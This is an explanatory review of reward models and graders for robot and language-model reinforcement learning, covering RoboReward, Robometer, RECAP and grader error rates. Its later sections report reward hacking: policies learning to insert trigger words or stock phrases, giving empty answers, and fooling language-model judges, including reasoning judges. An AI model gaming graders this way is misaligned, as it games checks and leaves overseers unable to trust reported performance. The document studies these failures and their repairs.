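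Without the invented failures, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.67 on 2,831 test videos whose scores people had checked, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. Those two general models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

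An average error doesn't show how often a model accepts failures. An error of 0.67 could mean that the model is one point off on two thirds of the videos, which would probably do little harm. It could also mean that the model scores five out of six videos correctly and gives the rest, all complete failures, a perfect score, which an agent could easily exploit.

Lee and colleagues chose a five-point progress scale after comparing it with success labels in simulation. Policies learned much more slowly from a model trained to predict success or failure than from one trained to predict progress, even though the true success reward worked well. A five-point progress score worked about as well as a continuous one. In the same simulations, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

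*Robometer* uses a larger and more varied collection of over a million attempts, from 21 kinds of robot and from videos of people. Many of these attempts are failures that nobody scored. The model learns from them by predicting which of two videos does the task better, which requires only the label that a demonstration is better than a failed attempt. It also learns to predict progress and success for each frame. Some extra failures come from playing part of a successful video backwards, the kind of data that *ProgressFlip* warns against.

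The researchers tested how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, in scenes new to all the models. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of attempts is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Robometer scored 0.64 and the smaller RoboReward model 0.50, which means they put 82 and 75 per cent of pairs in the right order if no scores were tied. A version of Robometer that learned only progress, from successful videos, scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and also adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, so contrasting successes with failures helps large models too.

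### What robots learned from the scores

Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm for 6,000 steps on each of two tasks, with rewards from either a person or a model. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
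| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The robot learned both tasks with RoboReward, but it learned them better with the person's labels. Lee and colleagues say that mistakes by the reward models help explain the difference. The success rates alone don't show whether the robot exploited those mistakes or learned more slowly because of them.

The Robometer experiments give clearer evidence of exploitation. The researchers fine-tuned the robot policy π₀ on a task where it initially succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and let the reward model decide when an attempt had succeeded. After 10,000 steps, the policy's success rate was 85 per cent with Robometer and 55 per cent with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it reached 70 per cent with Robometer and stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt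 and reinforced the mistake.

π₀ already picked up the wrong object sometimes, so the robot could exploit RoboReward without discovering a strange new state. However, Robometer's developers ran this comparison themselves, and they used the smaller RoboReward model, which is less accurate than the larger one on Lee and colleagues' test. Training with Robometer on the simpler task also took at most 45 minutes, and a longer run would give a policy more opportunity to find Robometer's own false positives. In detecting failures across 100 recorded attempts, Robometer's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) averaged 0.81 but was only 0.58 for folding a towel.

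### RECAP keeps people as the judges

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used a large pretrained model to assign credit to the steps in an attempt, but relied on people to judge whether the attempt succeeded. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call the method RECAP in *π*0.6*. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and every step before the end gets a reward of −1. A failed attempt also gets a large penalty at the end. A vision-language model with 670 million parameters then learns to predict the total reward still to come, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left.

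The predictions give each action an *advantage*, which measures whether it went better than expected:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + predicted value afterwards − predicted value before

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the model predicts 100 more steps. If the model predicts 70 more after the next ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = +20. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 130, the advantage is −40.

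The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, but each one comes with a line of text that marks its advantage as positive if it exceeds a threshold for that task, and as negative otherwise. When the robot works on its own, its prompt contains the positive line, so it produces the kind of action that went better than expected. RECAP is close to success conditioning, except that it selects single actions instead of whole attempts. People also take over during some attempts to correct mistakes, and the program always marks their corrections as positive.

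RECAP more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a smaller test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

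Amin and colleagues report no exploitation, though they didn't design their experiments to look for it. RECAP has the same protection as visitation matching, because people label the new attempts and the value model retrains on those labels. Amin and colleagues list human labelling as one of the method's limitations and suggest automating it. Using a reward model to label the attempts would save work but remove this protection.

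### How to grade a written answer

Developers also train language models on judgements of success, for example on whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Three kinds of grader are common:

- A *rule-based checker* is a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs computer code against a set of tests.
- An *outcome reward model* is a success classifier for text. To build one, a developer collects many solutions to problems with known answers, marks each solution right or wrong, and trains a language model with cross-entropy to predict the mark.
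- A *judge* is a language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict, sometimes with the answer key to help it.

Training with the first kind is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The checker has no learned parameters, but it needs an answer key or tests for every problem. An outcome reward model can grade problems without being given the answers, but it makes errors, as any trained classifier does.

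The labels used to train an outcome reward model usually depend only on the final answer, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out counts as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors, points out that counting such a solution as correct is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

### Step rewards from outcome labels alone

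A designer may want a reward for each step of a solution without paying anyone to mark the steps. One way is to build the outcome reward model from two copies of a language model. The original copy π₀ stays fixed while the other copy π learns. The score of a complete solution y is

score(y) = β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where β sets the scale. A logistic function turns the score into a probability of success, and training compares that probability with the right-or-wrong mark. The trained copy therefore learns to make right solutions more probable than the original did, and wrong solutions less probable.

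A language model's probability for a whole solution is the product of its probabilities for the successive steps. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

score(y) = Σ β log [π(yₜ | earlier steps) / π₀(yₜ | earlier steps)]

Each term in the sum is the reward for one step, called an *implicit process reward*. In the building with five places, suppose the original model turns from the hall to the doorway with probability 0.4, and training on outcome marks raises this to 0.9. With β = 1, the turn towards the doorway gets a reward of log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81, and the turn towards the ledge gets log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. If every other move is forced, its probability is 1 in both copies of the model and its reward is zero. Only the decision in the hall then has a nonzero reward, although the marks covered only complete attempts.

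The formula guarantees that the step rewards add up to the score for the whole solution, but individual steps may get the wrong share, and the policy can still exploit errors in the score. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence from PRIME, a training method based on implicit process rewards, that a step-level reward model becomes less accurate during training if it isn't updated.

### False positives, false negatives and J

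Gupta and Joshi describe a grader by two error rates. The *false-positive rate* ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the *false-negative rate* ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer therefore earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A perfect grader has J = 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0. The table gives J for four graders from studies in the review. The tests differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

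| Grader | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Trained reward model, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge applying a medical marking scheme | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 200 right, and is rewarded by the judge in the second row. The judge accepts about 168 of the right answers and 269 of the wrong ones, so its precision is 38 per cent. A common training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. The average reward is 0.436. Right answers average 0.838, which is 0.402 more, and wrong ones average 0.336, which is 0.100 less. With a perfect grader the differences would be +0.8 and −0.2, so using this judge multiplies both by 0.502, which is J.

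Training can therefore still move in the right direction when most of the accepted answers are wrong. (GRPO also changes the size of the step by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.) But this calculation assumes that the errors are random, so that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. The policy can then raise its reward only by giving more right answers.

Rad and colleagues (2026), whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, predict that the speed of learning is proportional to J when J is positive, and that learning stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative. Their experiments on programming problems were consistent with this, although false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. With J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

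Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues (2025), also covered in the review, reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 5 to 72 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 per cent without the errors, but a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training stops after a fixed time or includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.

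One finding doesn't fit the theory. When a group trained a Qwen mathematics model on random rewards, for which J is zero, its accuracy on a standard test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the test questions were in the Qwen model's training data. This matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

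### Errors that a policy can trigger

Errors are *systematic* when they depend on what the answer contains. Suppose a grader accepts any answer with a certain word in it, and the word appears in 5 per cent of wrong answers. Before training, ρ⁺ is 0.05 and J is 0.95, which looks excellent. An answer with the word always gets a reward of 1, while other answers get 0.2 on average if the model is right a fifth of the time, so training makes the word more common. Once the word appears in every answer, ρ⁺ is 1 and J is 0. All answers then get the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

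Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums of three to six decimal numbers, whose answers a program can always check. They started with a correct checker and added one kind of error at a time. The table shows how often the trained models answered new questions correctly.

| Checker used in training | Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo, 7 billion parameters |
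|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80% |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

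Each row is a separate training run. Qwen improved from 20.6 to 64.3 per cent with the polite word and then stopped improving, but with the programming word it lost the ability it started with. Models rewarded for the polite word usually put it at the beginning and then worked out the sum, while those rewarded for the programming word wrote something that looked like a computer program, followed by an invented result.

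Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*. They take the original model's answers that contain the trigger, subtract the average true reward for the same question from each answer's true reward, divide by the standard deviation, and average the results. A positive figure means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than others. They then train OLMo separately with each of 51 three-word phrases as the trigger. The table shows four of them.

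| Conditional advantage | Share of original answers with the phrase | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |

The phrases in the last two rows are about equally harmful, but only the common one caused a collapse. The model rarely produced the other phrase, so it was seldom rewarded for it, while correct answers kept earning rewards. Similarly, the programming word didn't affect a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, because that model never wrote the word during training and so never learned that it earned a reward.

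The programming word also lost most of its effect when the checker accepted it only half the time, and accuracy rose almost as it did with a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to the trigger's low conditional advantage, but the same word, with the same conditional advantage, caused a collapse when the checker always accepted it. A more likely reason is that a wrong answer with the word received an average reward of 0.5 while a right answer always received 1, so the model could increase its reward by learning to add. This also fits the result when the checker accepted the word 80 per cent of the time, where Qwen began to collapse and then recovered after about 100 steps.

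A checker that makes fewer errors can produce a worse model. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one, training plateaued. When they changed the checker to accept near misses on only one side, the models ended up less accurate, probably because the reward now pushed their answers in one direction.

Systematic false negatives did much less damage. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums as usual, though with a delay. A policy can learn to avoid a false negative without becoming less accurate, as long as the checker still accepts some right answers.

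These were small models on an artificial task, although a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern. Because the task was artificial, the researchers knew exactly which errors the checker made and could measure true accuracy throughout.

### Which real graders have policies exploited?

Rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were correct. Tests for computer code have the opposite weakness. They accept some wrong solutions because they can't cover every case. In an audit by Rajan (2026), a program that searched for flaws found a wrong solution that passed the tests on 28.5 per cent of the tasks it examined from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark.

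A policy doesn't necessarily exploit such gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studies mistakes already present in a public set of programming tests. It reports that the faulty tests raised the reward during training by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2, and that the share of the reward that went to wrong solutions didn't grow over 800 steps. The mistakes were systematic, but the policy apparently found no general way to trigger them.

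Language-model judges have fared worse. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes judges that accept answers with no content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. When one such judge supplied the reward in training, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became the same short phrase. In another experiment in the review, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers.

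Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of model-based grader for mathematics. A *generative* grader writes out a judgement, and a *discriminative* one outputs a score directly. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, simple patterns fooled the generative graders in up to 78 per cent of cases, while the discriminative graders stayed robust. After about 450 steps of training with a fine-tuned generative grader, the reward kept rising while true performance fell behind, but the policy did not exploit the discriminative grader. Egashira and colleagues note that model-based graders in the same study were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, but led to worse policies because they were easier to exploit.

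Discriminative graders are not always safe. Models that score single steps of reasoning also output a number directly, and policies have exploited several of them. In one case, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71 to 31 per cent. One of the exploited models had withstood an attack that used its gradients to search for weaknesses, so passing such a test before training doesn't guarantee safety during it.

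Judges that reason before they answer may only make exploitation harder to notice. In a study of creative writing and similar tasks, policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained on reasoning judges scored well even with a stronger judge that the researchers used as the standard, but partly by fooling it too. An outside check is useful only if the policy can't mislead it in the same way.

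Errors can grow without a collapse, as they did with the medical judge in the earlier table. Despite a high J of 0.83, the policy learned to meet more of the judge's criteria in ways that didn't deserve credit. The share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39 per cent early in training to 65 per cent later. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

### Repairing a grader during training

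The repairs resemble those for robot classifiers. Li, Wu and Liu, who observed the five collapses, collected the inputs that their judge had wrongly accepted and fine-tuned it to reject them. Over ten runs, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two data sets. But a new search found inputs that the repaired judges accepted 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

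A panel of language-model judges offers less protection than its size suggests, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. One study estimated that nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Occasional access to a correct grader can help more. Egashira and colleagues used the true checker on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. Using the true checker on one step in ten removed most of the effect of errors that had caused a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger, because they had learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which earned the full reward from both checkers.
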